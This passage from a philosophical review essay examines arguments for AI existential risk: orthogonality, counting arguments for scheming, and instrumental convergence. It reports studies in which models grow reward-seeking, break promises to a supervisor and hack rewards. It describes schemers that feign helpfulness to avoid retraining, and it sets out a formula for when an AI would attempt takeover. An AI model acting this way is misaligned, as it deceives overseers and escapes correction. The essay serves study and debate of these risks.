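2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

An argument fails if a word changes meaning partway through. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark. According to Müller and Cannon, "intelligence" in step 1 means general intelligence, the kind humans have, since we would lose control only to something that surpassed us in almost everything. In step 2, they say, it means instrumental intelligence, or skill at achieving given goals.

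Müller and Cannon try using each meaning of "intelligence" in both steps. If both steps are about general intelligence, step 2 becomes doubtful. Humans have general intelligence and can reflect on their goals. Even someone brought up to count grains of sand could come to wonder whether it was worth doing, so a being that surpassed us in everything should be able to do the same. If both steps are about instrumental intelligence, step 1 becomes doubtful instead. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human but threatens nobody, because it only evaluates positions on the board. A dangerous successor would have to realize that it can't win if somebody turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think so widely would never realize that some things are more important than winning at Go.

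They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to follow orders, while the general keeps redefining the problem and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. But this example supports their opponents, because the general revises many plans without ever asking whether to win the war.

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) answers that the argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals. But an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips would judge a switch to preserving ecosystems by that goal, since it has no other standard. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it usually wouldn't switch. It might do so if a more powerful AI threatened to destroy every paperclip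 it found unless the first AI changed its goal, and promised a mountain of paperclips if it did.

Häggström compares the thoughts that a superintelligent Go player would supposedly never reach to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese, which it would never reach either. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", then "keeping a promise is better than not keeping it" is false, other things being equal, and an intelligent system will not believe it.

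Müller and Cannon could reply that "better" means *morally* better. Häggström accepts that this would defeat most of his reasoning if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and anyone who learned them had to act on them. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He also admits that his reply is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI could have a stable final goal such as making paperclips, which the Tall Order would rule out.

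Häggström doubts the Tall Order but can't exclude it, so he concludes that the existential risk is still above zero. That is a very weak conclusion, since hardly anything has a risk of exactly zero. He is aware of this, and says he has other grounds for his own estimate of the risk from AI over the next hundred years, which is about 10%.

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even the last part of the Tall Order would not protect us. Many philosophers are internalists, who hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 41% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards this view. Dung asks us to imagine a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics but feels no urge to behave well. An internalist can admit that such people exist and say that they don't sincerely judge anything to be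 right. An internalist can likewise say that an AI that calls killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips wasn't making a sincere moral judgement, but this wouldn't make the AI any less dangerous.

This doesn't quite answer Häggström's worry, since he stipulated that intelligence guarantees whatever understanding is needed to be moved by morality. But Dung shows that internalism alone gives no such guarantee. Anyone who believes superintelligence would be benign still has to show that anything extremely good at planning must care about morality.

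But people do change their final goals. Bostrom's own example is someone who doesn't care for children in general but decides to have a child because they expect to love this one for its own sake. Dung answers that our truly final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. This is hard to believe, since hunger strikers sometimes starve themselves to death for a cause. His other answer is that AI may differ from people, because training may fix an AI's goals without involving its reasoning, while human goals may be more open to reason.

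### Values learned from human writing

The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that real minds don't combine intelligence with arbitrary goals. Living things must act to stay alive, and natural selection has given them preferences that help. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry before the poison can kill it. Language models have no such history and, Heylighen thinks, no drive to survive or dominate. They take their goals from users' requests, and they absorb human values along with knowledge by learning from human writing. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to them.

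Even if he is right about language models, someone could still build another kind of AI with a terrible goal. But his claim is about systems that people actually build, so it bears on how likely such a goal is. If true, it gives us a reason to expect an AI to be more like a gifted child than like a random possible mind.

However, human writing contains every sort of human value, so a model that learns from it how doctors comfort patients also learns how swindlers flatter widows. *Orthogonality is expensive*, a post on LessWrong, claims more modestly than Heylighen that models trained on broad data are good at pursuing any goal that humans would plausibly have. On this view, sand-counting is a less likely goal, but anything dictators have wanted is still possible.

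According to the same post, good goals will probably become harder to secure once developers use reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long-term plans. In this kind of training, a system tries various actions, and those that earn a reward become more likely. If the reward depends only on the outcome, training may favour methods the model would not have picked up from decent people's writing.

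Heylighen also argues more generally that separating intelligence from values would cripple it. An agent that tried to calculate the value of every possible outcome would never finish, since even 20 yes-or-no decisions can combine in more than a million ways. To act at all, it has to know what is relevant, and he thinks values supply that knowledge. But if this showed that a capable mind must have *good* values, it would prove too much, because it would also imply that tyrants, who can tell what is relevant to their aims, could not plan wars.

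Selection might also act on future AI systems. If many of them compete, those that care about becoming more intelligent may outlast those that only want to count sand. But a system can care about becoming more intelligent without caring about people.

### What might set an AI apart

Gifted children have human bodies, human parents and a need for other people. Someone who argues that we should fear AI more than gifted children can add the premise that an AI's goals come from a process with no equivalent of these.

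Bostrom gives good reasons to think that biology affects motivation. Evolved creatures tend to care about food, injury and offspring, and social ones may also care about loyalty and reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of this. But biology doesn't keep all humans decent, and a model that learns from human writing may acquire some of our concerns without having a body. Peter Railton, whose work Dung discusses, suggests another way an artificial mind could come to care: learning to respond to what matters morally and learning to respond to everything else may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. Dung replies that moral ability is different from moral motivation. This is a good reply to the claim that a superintelligence must be good. It is weaker against the suggestion that a system that learns to understand people will usually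 come to care about them in the process, which only evidence about real systems could settle.

Raising a child is harder to compare with training an AI. Parents have years to correct a child who can't yet do much damage. Developers correct their models too, and nearly all developers want an AI that won't hurt people. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* suggests that, for all we know, building such an AI might be about as easy as building any other kind.

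Dung offers evidence to the contrary. Developers can train a system to excel at almost any reward function (the rule that scores its behaviour), even one that isn't sensible. Some systems that play video games have collected rewards without playing as their designers intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. An added premise needs this kind of support, because you can accept the evidence whatever you think about the risk of extinction. But people do something similar. Heylighen mentions teachers who teach to the test when they are judged on their pupils' results. Games are also narrow tasks, and Dung leaves open whether so many different reward functions could also produce a system that solves a wide range of real-world problems.

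To show that a bad goal is likely and not just possible, the defender would like to claim that developers build intelligence and goals by two processes that hardly affect each other. Then progress in making AI clever would be no evidence of progress in making it good. *Distinguishing claims about training vs deployment* calls this the process orthogonality thesis. Its author and a commenter agree that a strong version is wrong, because a system has to learn some goal that makes it behave well in training. The commenter still thinks that abilities could improve faster than goals do. That is a serious worry, but it doesn't show how likely a bad goal is.

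Dependence on other people explains how people behave better than it explains what goals they have. Even a ruthless person needs farmers and doctors, and fears prison. An AI that needed nobody would lack these restraints, which would make a bad goal more dangerous in that AI than in a person, but would not make the bad goal more likely.

In the comments on the same post, one participant argued that every goal anyone had spelled out for a superintelligence seemed to end in catastrophe, even "Place this strawberry on that plate, then do nothing else". Another replied that this "proves far too much", since people are general intelligences and can move a strawberry without harming anyone. The first suspected that people are safe only because they share our values or lack the power to do otherwise. If you woke up in the body of a giant robot on an alien planet, and the aliens who trained you ordered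 you to put a berry on a plate, you probably wouldn't bother. You would be smarter and faster than they are, and could easily seize their computers and rescue your friends on Earth. But you would already care about something other than the berry. The disagreement about AI is over whether training would give it anything else to care about.

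## Counting possible goals, and the same argument applied to overfitting

The orthogonality thesis implies only that an AI could have a bad goal. Some people try to show that this is likely by counting possible goals. They say that far more goals are bad than good, so an AI will probably end up with a bad one.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) examines a version of this argument about what he calls schemers, AIs that perform well in training because they plan to gain power later. A schemer that wanted to fill the world with paperclips, for example, might be honest and helpful while its developers could still retrain it, and start making paperclips once they couldn't.

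### The strict argument and the hazy one

Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. What Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument then runs:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to score well. It has to want gold coins, or something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Whether it wants paperclips, staples or happiness, it will collect coins for now, provided that scheming is a good way to get what it wants.
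3. So more of the possible models that score well are schemers than non-schemers.
4. So, other things equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doubts the last step. Most arrangements of car parts don't make a car, but factories can build cars because they don't arrange the parts at random. The strict argument allows for some selection, since it counts only models that score well. But training might also favour some high scorers over others.

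Carlsmith gives a made-up example in which there are 2^100 schemer-like goals for every other goal that scores well. If each step of training can halve the range of goals, a hundred extra steps are enough to find one of the rare non-schemer goals, and a large training run may have more than a million steps. This helps only if something in training favours non-schemers, because extra steps wouldn't change the odds if both kinds of model did equally well in every respect. Carlsmith thinks schemers might do slightly worse, because they have to spend some effort on plotting.

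What we count also matters. Suppose a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, and you want to guess where Bob had dinner. If you don't know which food he prefers, the ratio is some evidence that he ate Chinese food, but it doesn't make Chinese food ten times as likely as Mexican, because he may love Mexican food.

Carlsmith therefore relies more on a weaker argument, which he calls hazy. There seem to be lots of ways for a model to become a schemer and still score well in training, so unless we have a good account of why training won't produce one, we should take the possibility seriously. He admits that this argument is "unprincipled and informal". After weighing other considerations too, he estimates a chance of about 25% that ordinary training methods would turn an advanced, goal-directed AI into a schemer.

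### Why neural networks should be unable to add

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, apply the same reasoning to overfitting. A neural network, the kind of model behind most current AI, overfits when it gets its training examples right but does badly on new ones, like a pupil who has memorized the answers to last year's exam. It generalizes if it does well on new examples too.

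There are more ways for a network to overfit than to generalize, because generalizing requires it to do something fairly specific with examples it has never seen, while overfitting lets it do almost anything with them. So, other things equal, we should expect networks to overfit.

One of their examples is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 such numbers, from 0 to 9,999, so there are 100 million pairs to add. The sums run from 0 to 19,998, which makes 19,999 possible answers. The training set had 992 pairs, leaving 99,999,008 that the network had never seen. The number of functions that get every training pair right is therefore

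$$19{,}999^{\,99{,}999{,}008},$$

because each unseen pair could have any of the 19,999 answers. If you drew one of these functions at random, it would get each unseen pair right with probability 1/19,999, or about 0.005%. You would expect some 5,000 correct answers out of nearly 100 million. The chance of getting even half of them right is so small that the software Belrose and Pope used rounded it to zero. Yet real networks do generalize on this task.

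The counting argument also implies that bigger networks should generalize worse, since they can represent more bad functions. According to Belrose and Pope, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones, and never worse, if developers adjust the training settings for width.

Real networks can compute the bad functions, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by looking for such networks on purpose. They trained a network to sort examples into two classes, and changed the loss so that it also rewarded the network for doing badly on a separate set of examples. They found many networks that were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary training found a network that scored 98.5%, even though most of the bad networks had parameters close to its own.

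This is a fair comparison, and it refutes the strict argument as Carlsmith states it. Both arguments go from "more of the models that do well in training are bad" to "training will probably produce a bad one", and we know the conclusion is false for overfitting.

Generalizing correctly to new inputs does not show that training avoids schemers, because a network can do this perfectly and still have goals its developers don't share. A schemer trying to look useful would also add new pairs of numbers correctly.

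### Three ways to draw a random chord

Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments go wrong by relying on the principle of indifference, the rule that outcomes should get equal probability when there is no reason to think one more likely than another.

The principle works well for dice, but people make dice so that each face comes up equally often. In other cases its answer depends on how you list the outcomes. In a famous example from the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand, you draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a chord (a straight line joining two points on the circle) at random. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle?

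- **Choose the two ends at random.** Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first end. The chord is longer than a side if its other end falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- **Choose a radius, and then a point on it.** Draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius. Each side of the triangle is half a radius from the centre, so the chord is longer than a side if the point is nearer than that. The probability is 1/2.
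- **Choose the chord's midpoint anywhere inside the circle.** The chord is longer than a side if the midpoint falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius. The smaller circle has a quarter of the area, so the probability is 1/4.

Each method treats all its outcomes as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. If we knew how someone was drawing the chords, we could work out the answer.

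The same thing happens with schemers. Carlsmith sorts the models that might score well into four types: those that want what their developers reward, those that want something closely connected with it, those that want reward, and schemers. If we give each type the same probability, the chance of a schemer is 1/4. If we consider only whether the model is a schemer or not, it is 1/2. If we count individual goals, it is close to 1. (Theorems about power-seeking that count goals have to make a similar choice.)

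Some philosophers try to save the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer proposes applying it only to whatever explains the other facts in a case. Someone who accepts this might say that an AI's goals explain its behaviour, so we may count possible goals but not possible functions, and the parallel with overfitting fails. Belrose and Pope answer that behaviour is more basic than goals. In their view, a trained network has many habits, triggered by different situations, and people describe some of these habits as a goal.

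That seems hasty, at least for capable agents. If you book a flight because you want to go to New York, that wish partly explains the booking. The same would be true of an AI that planned at length towards a goal it could state. But even if goals explain behaviour, it doesn't follow that training is equally likely to produce each of them. A person's wish to visit New York is real, but people are still much more likely to want to go there than to a particular car park in Nebraska.

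### What is ignorance worth?

Belrose and Pope say the hazy argument also fails, because there are "lots of ways" to overfit too. Carlsmith replies that it would have been reasonable to take overfitting seriously before anyone knew how neural networks behave. He gives the example of a town of a thousand people, one of whom is a murderer. Without other evidence, you wouldn't give a particular man a 50% chance of being guilty just because "either he did it or he didn't". Some sort of counting seems right here, and a critic who rejects counting altogether has to explain why.

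In another of Carlsmith's examples, Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one. It also has a thousand cinemas and a hundred golf courses. You learn that Bob went golfing last week, although counting venues would have led you to expect a film. Carlsmith doesn't think you can infer much from this about where Bob eats.

He is right that one failure doesn't make counting worthless. But neural networks have learned to recognize faces, transcribe speech and follow instructions, and for each of these tasks there were vastly more ways to fit the training data badly than well. If Bob chose the rarer option every weekend for years, you would stop predicting his weekends by counting buildings. The hazy argument still gives a reason not to rule out schemers before looking at how training works, but it gives little support to any particular probability,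 including 25%.

Some commenters on Belrose and Pope's essay defended counting in another way, by counting the settings of a network's parameters instead of the functions they compute. Many different settings can compute the same function, and simple functions tend to have more settings than complicated ones. If you count settings, you should therefore expect networks to find simple patterns such as addition, so the parallel with overfitting is no longer an objection to counting.

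This is an improvement, but the argument now depends mostly on simplicity. One commenter imagined a biased coin that comes up heads 600 times in 1,000 flips. Almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, yet you can be confident that the chance of heads is close to 60%. You can't just count the possibilities when some are far more probable than others. The improved argument works only if training gives more weight to schemers than to all the other models that score well, and the commenters disagreed about whether it does. One of them complained that "you don't get what you want out of training" proves too much as a general objection to neural networks, since people train useful translators and image classifiers every day.

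Overfitting is also easier to detect than scheming. Engineers spent decades learning to prevent overfitting, and they could test a network on examples kept out of the training set and abandon any method that gave bad results. Nobody knows an equivalent method for scheming, because a schemer would try to pass the test. Our success against overfitting is therefore a weak reason to expect success against scheming. This difference doesn't rescue the strict argument, because the result still depends on how people train networks and not only on the count.

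Belrose and Pope go further and put the chance that future AI systems will spontaneously become schemers at perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting a few arguments for scheming can't justify such a low number. They also give some evidence against scheming, for instance that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little. A schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically on noticing a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reason to think scheming less likely, but capable models already respond very differently to small changes in a question when the changes matter.

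### Legs, proteins and contraceptives

Creationists have long used a counting argument against evolution. Proteins are chains of smaller molecules, and almost every possible chain would be useless to a living thing. They conclude that working proteins could not have arisen without a designer. The count may be correct, but natural selection doesn't pick chains at random. It keeps the variants that work slightly better, and further variants arise from those.

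A similar argument would wrongly predict that intelligent animals don't have legs. Of all the possible genomes that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse, presumably only a tiny fraction would produce legs, and most would produce masses of brain tissue. Mice, dogs and humans all have legs because their ancestors had to move around, so predicting legs requires knowing what selection favoured.

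People who worry about AI also appeal to natural selection. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that evolution shaped humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraceptives. Training an AI to do one thing might likewise leave it with a different goal. A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay mentions that the book's website gives a reason that sounds like a counting argument: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training."

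Critics object that developers have much more control over training than evolution had over us. Natural selection couldn't prepare our ancestors for contraceptives, but developers can look for situations in which a model goes wrong and add them to its training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. When they put the coin in random places in a couple of per cent of the training games, the agent learned to go for the coin. A great many strange goals would still have fitted all those games, but the agent didn't learn any of them.

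Belrose and Pope compare people who worry about AI risk to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that natural selection couldn't make a frog aim at flies rather than at little black dots. Most black dots where frogs live are flies, so either aim would feed the frog equally well. Belrose and Pope think the difference hardly matters, because selection only has to produce a frog that behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. But the difference would matter a great deal if the frog moved somewhere full of black dots that weren't flies. Humans went through a similar change when contraceptives let them have sex without having children, and an AI that becomes much more powerful will also be in a situation its training didn't include.

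The human example shows that selection can produce intelligent beings whose goals differ from what it selected for. But it is only one example, and not an extreme one, since most people still want children. We can't infer from it how often training will do the same to an AI.

### What training selects

To rescue the counting argument, a defender must add the premise that training does not select strongly for the goals we want. This premise would distinguish AI goals from addition, because training selects very strongly for correct sums. People can also investigate whether it is true.

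Some researchers have borrowed a tool for this from evolutionary biology, the Price equation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to a small model of reinforcement learning:

$$T_{t+1} - T_t = \text{Cov}(\omega_t, s)$$

Here T is the average level of some trait in the model's outputs, s is how strongly a given output shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which one training step multiplies that output's probability. The covariance on the right is positive if outputs that show the trait tend to become more likely. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user, and a training step multiplies the probability of each by 1.8. The share of flattering answers rises by 8 percentage points to 18%, and the covariance is 0.08.

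In this model, a trait can spread without being rewarded itself if it tends to accompany something that is. But a trait that never appears in any output has a covariance of zero and can't spread. The number of possible goals isn't in the equation, so it could matter only through the model's starting point. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* likewise treats an AI's motivations as depending on both what training selects and how likely each pattern of thought was to begin with.

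In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for one unwanted trait, reward-seeking, in a real system. A reward-seeking model does what it predicts its grader (the program that scores its outputs) will reward, even if users or developers want something else. The trait is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

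They therefore gave models false beliefs about the grader. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of one reinforcement learning run, which aimed to make it more capable and included no safety training. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which said that the grader preferred one style of code while OpenAI's leadership preferred another. A second copy learned the reverse. If both copies write in whatever style they think the grader likes, their behaviour depends on the grader. Telling a model directly what the grader wants would work less well, since it might realize it was being tested.

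Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones, although the increase varied in size and was uncertain on some tasks. When the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the company's leadership, the results changed much less.

The same researchers also tested honesty. They gave the model a task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool but could finish only by using it.

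| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more honest when it predicted that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it predicted otherwise. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify a report.

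This is good evidence for the added premise, at least where developers train only for capabilities, but weaker evidence about finished products, which normally also get safety training. It also doesn't support the conclusion that training will produce schemers. In Carlsmith's count, a model whose goal is reward for its own sake is a non-schemer with a rather specific goal. Højmark and colleagues' test can't distinguish such a model from one that pleases the grader as part of a longer plan. If o3 had acquired a goal more or less at random, there would be no particular reason for it to focus more and more on its grader, so training seems to have selected quite strongly, though not for what the developers wanted.

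The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried and failed to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Reward-seeking might appear only after much more reinforcement learning, or only with some kinds of task. But Højmark and colleagues cite signs of it at another company, Anthropic, which found activity suggesting awareness of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes it sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.

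*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and colleagues, Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that task variety is one such pressure. A trick for passing one kind of coding test is useless in a chemistry task, but working out what the grader rewards is useful in both. In that post's simple mathematical model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still become dominant if the training is varied enough.

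Scheming would work on every task too, since a schemer also tries to please the grader. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that a schemer has to keep checking whether pleasing the grader still serves its long-term goal. If that extra reasoning never affects what it does in training, training may remove it and leave a model whose only goal is to score well. Such a model would have no secret plan for when nobody could grade it, but its developers would have little idea what it would do then.

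## Instrumental convergence tested on ordinary people

We may be able to predict some of the goals an AI will pursue as a means to other goals, even if we can't predict its final goals. According to Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve many different final goals in many different situations, so they are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". His examples are survival, keeping one's present final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

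AI agents have already learned to take control of resources in a game. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) describes how OpenAI trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned a reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for spotting them. Neither earned anything for touching the blocks and ramps, but both learned to control them. The hiders barricaded themselves in a room. When the seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, the hiders learned to grab the ramp first and lock it inside.

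### Three claims

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that Bostrom's statement combines two claims, and that an argument for catastrophe needs another, much stronger one:

- Usefulness: power would help to achieve a wide range of final goals.
- Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power.
- Catastrophic pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its own.

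It's hard to deny that power is useful, since it is more or less the ability to get what you want. But an agent usually has several goals, and what serves one may damage another, so it doesn't follow that the agent will pursue power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds "an element of truth" in the idea that power is a convergent goal, but thinks it may not help us predict much. We can't always tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know what the agent wants. Whether a printing press gives someone more power than a cannon, for example, depends on whether they want to win an argument or a siege.

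The three claims matter because of the larger argument they support. Slightly simplified, Carlsmith's version predicts that by 2070:

1. People will be able to build, and afford, AI systems that are very capable, make plans, and understand what they could do with power over humans.
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but still look attractive to use.
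4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage.
5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps of his argument are true at about 5% in 2021, and at more than 10% a year later. Instrumental convergence is the main support for steps 3 and 4, and Thorstad argues that steps 5 and 6 depend on catastrophic pursuit.

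Carlsmith claims that an AI that makes plans for a bad goal, and understands how power would help, will generally seek power unless something prevents it. He calls this an empirical claim, so evidence could show that it is false. He doesn't say that every faulty AI will seek power. Suppose an AI that runs an electrical grid wrongly sends all the electricity to one of two towns during storms. This may do a lot of harm, but the AI is seeking power only if it does something like hacking into more computers or stopping the engineers from replacing it.

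### Bank robbery and romance

The same reasoning seems to apply to people:

1. Money and power would help you to achieve almost any goal.
2. Intelligent agents pursue whatever would help them to achieve their goals.
3. So you will probably seize as much money and power as you can, whatever this does to everyone else.

Most people don't behave like this. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about things like fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) gives the example of wanting some good romance. Ruling the universe might help with that, but it would be so difficult and expensive that the idea is "entirely laughable" as a step towards almost any human goal.

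These examples show different gaps in the argument. Thorstad's bank robber would get away with the robbery, so only conscience would prevent it. Someone looking for love, even without a conscience, would do better to go on a date than to raise an army. To show that an AI would take over the world, a defender of the argument has to explain why neither conscience nor the availability of better ways to reach its goals would stop it.

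### When the checks fail

Carlsmith answers that people seem modest mainly because of their circumstances. Few of us try to found a billion-dollar company, because it would take a lot of work and we would probably fail, but most of us would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. We also live among people about as capable as we are, under laws that punish theft, and many of us think theft is wrong. Without these constraints, human power-seeking can be very dangerous.

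There is some historical support for his view. The French constitution barred President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte from a second term, so he staged a coup in 1851 and became emperor a year later. But crossing the street for a cheque harms nobody, so that example supports the claim that people pursue resources, not that they do so to the point of catastrophe. To judge how well the argument predicts human behaviour, we would also need to know how many people could have seized power safely and didn't, as well as how many did. Plenty of presidents who commanded an army have left office at the end of their term.

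A defender can reply that a few usurpers are enough. Step 4 is only the claim that *some* AI systems will seek power, whereas Thorstad's catastrophic pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents. This is a good reply, but a few usurpers can't do much if everyone else resists them. Louis-Napoléon succeeded because the army obeyed him. One power-hungry AI among many decent ones would have to win the others over or defeat them. The outlook is worse if most of the AI systems are copies of one model, because they may all have the same fault.

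People's behaviour supports the claim that agents often pursue power when doing so takes little effort or risk, but not the claim that most intelligent agents would disempower everyone else if they could.

### What an AI would have to be like

*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* sorts the conditions for a rational takeover attempt into three groups: the ability to plan, goals of the right kind, and incentives that favour takeover overall. We can write the last condition as a formula. An agent that weighs up its options will attempt a takeover if

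$$p(W - H) - (1 - p)F > U,$$

where p is its chance of success, W is how much a successful takeover would help with its main goal, H is how bad it considers the harm to humans, F is the cost of failing, and U is what it could get by lawful means. If W − H + F is positive, the agent needs a chance of success above

$$\frac{U + F}{W - H + F}.$$

Here are some invented numbers:

| The agent | U | W | H | F | Chance of success it needs |
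|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares about people, has a modest goal | 60 | 100 | 40 | 50 | No chance is high enough |
| Doesn't care about people | 60 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 73% |
| Cares about people, has a vast goal | 60 | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 11% |
| Doesn't care about people, loses nothing by failing | 60 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Doesn't care about people, gains little lawfully | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 | 40% |

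A defender of the argument can therefore distinguish AI from ordinary people by saying that an AI would care too little about us, that some other goal would outweigh its concern for us, that it could take over with little effort or risk, or that it would gain more by force than by lawful means.

The formula also assumes that the agent considers takeover at all. Grace imagines AI systems that behave like someone trying to make Walmart profitable. They forecast sales and plan strategy, but never think of manipulating everybody's brains because that isn't the kind of thing they learned to do. Carlsmith agrees that training might produce such systems, but doubts that it would be easy, since the AI would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore that. Most people likewise go for years without considering murder as a way to get promoted, though this may be because murder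 would rarely get them what they want.

### Too little concern for people

Thorstad uses the term "catastrophic underweighting" for an AI caring far less than it should about disempowering humans. One reason to expect this is that developers can't state exactly what they want, so they reward something easier to measure. In one experiment, an agent earned rewards for seeing fewer tomatoes that needed water, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Another agent learned to open chests with keys, but when it was later surrounded by keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. If a similar error left an AI without concern for humans, we might not notice until it was powerful.

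But these were very simple systems, and a small error in an AI's values need not be a disaster. As Thorstad says, an AI that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea is misaligned, but not in a way that should worry anyone. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. A child drawing a face from memory may forget the nose, but an AI trained on thousands of photographs hardly ever does. Likewise, a programmer writing down human values might forget something essential that a trained model would pick up. This is encouraging, but a missing value is harder to notice than a missing nose, because it may stay hidden until the AI faces a choice that depends on it.

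Thorstad also reports asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Asked whether it would give every living human tumours to speed up the research, it answered no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence, mainly because an AI that had merely learned what we wanted to hear would have given the same answer. GPT-4o also came out in 2024, and far more capable systems have since replaced it.

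### A goal that outweighs everything else

An AI could also care about people and still sacrifice them for something it cared about more, which Thorstad calls "rapid swamping". The question to GPT-4o came from an example by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which an AI induces tumours in everyone because human trials are the fastest way to find a cure. In the table, the agent with a vast goal cares about people as much as the one with a modest goal, but it will attempt a takeover even when its chance of success is far smaller.

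Such an AI would need a goal for which extra power stays useful, and many goals aren't like that. As Grace says, a player who mainly wants to win a timed chess game shouldn't spend the time making money to invest in better chess. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, so companies may have little reason to build AI systems that do.

Some companies may want an AI to pursue open-ended goals such as increasing profits, and training might produce long-term goals by accident. A few people also have goals like these. Revolutionaries have killed millions for the sake of a perfect society, usually without thinking of themselves as enemies of humanity. A defender of the instrumental convergence argument would therefore have to show that such goals will be more common or more dangerous in AI than in people.

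### Could takeover be cheap?

Grace agrees that an AI could probably take over the world more easily than a person could. It might survive the collapse of civilisation, and it wouldn't need to keep us alive for company. But for the argument to work, takeover would have to go from a laughable plan to the best one available for most goals, and whether AI makes it that much easier is a quantitative question.

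One reason for doubt is that people get most of their power from society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people alive at the time. An AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann wouldn't be able to replace a whole society, especially if it couldn't own property or vote and nobody trusted it.

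The comparison is less reassuring if there are many such systems, and developers can copy an AI in a way that nobody could copy von Neumann. Grace thinks that AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over. It is therefore plausible that a large population of very advanced systems working together could take over easily, but much less plausible that any one of them could.

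### Trade or force

People with different goals usually trade, compromise or go to court rather than fight. We need criminal law mostly because people's goals differ, so peaceful cooperation doesn't depend on perfectly shared values. Similarly, an AI that wanted more computers could buy them with money it had earned.

Trade is most attractive when each side can hurt the other or has something to offer. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa, collected a room full of gold as ransom, and had him killed anyway. If an AI became much stronger than us and didn't need our work, it might have as little reason to trade with us.

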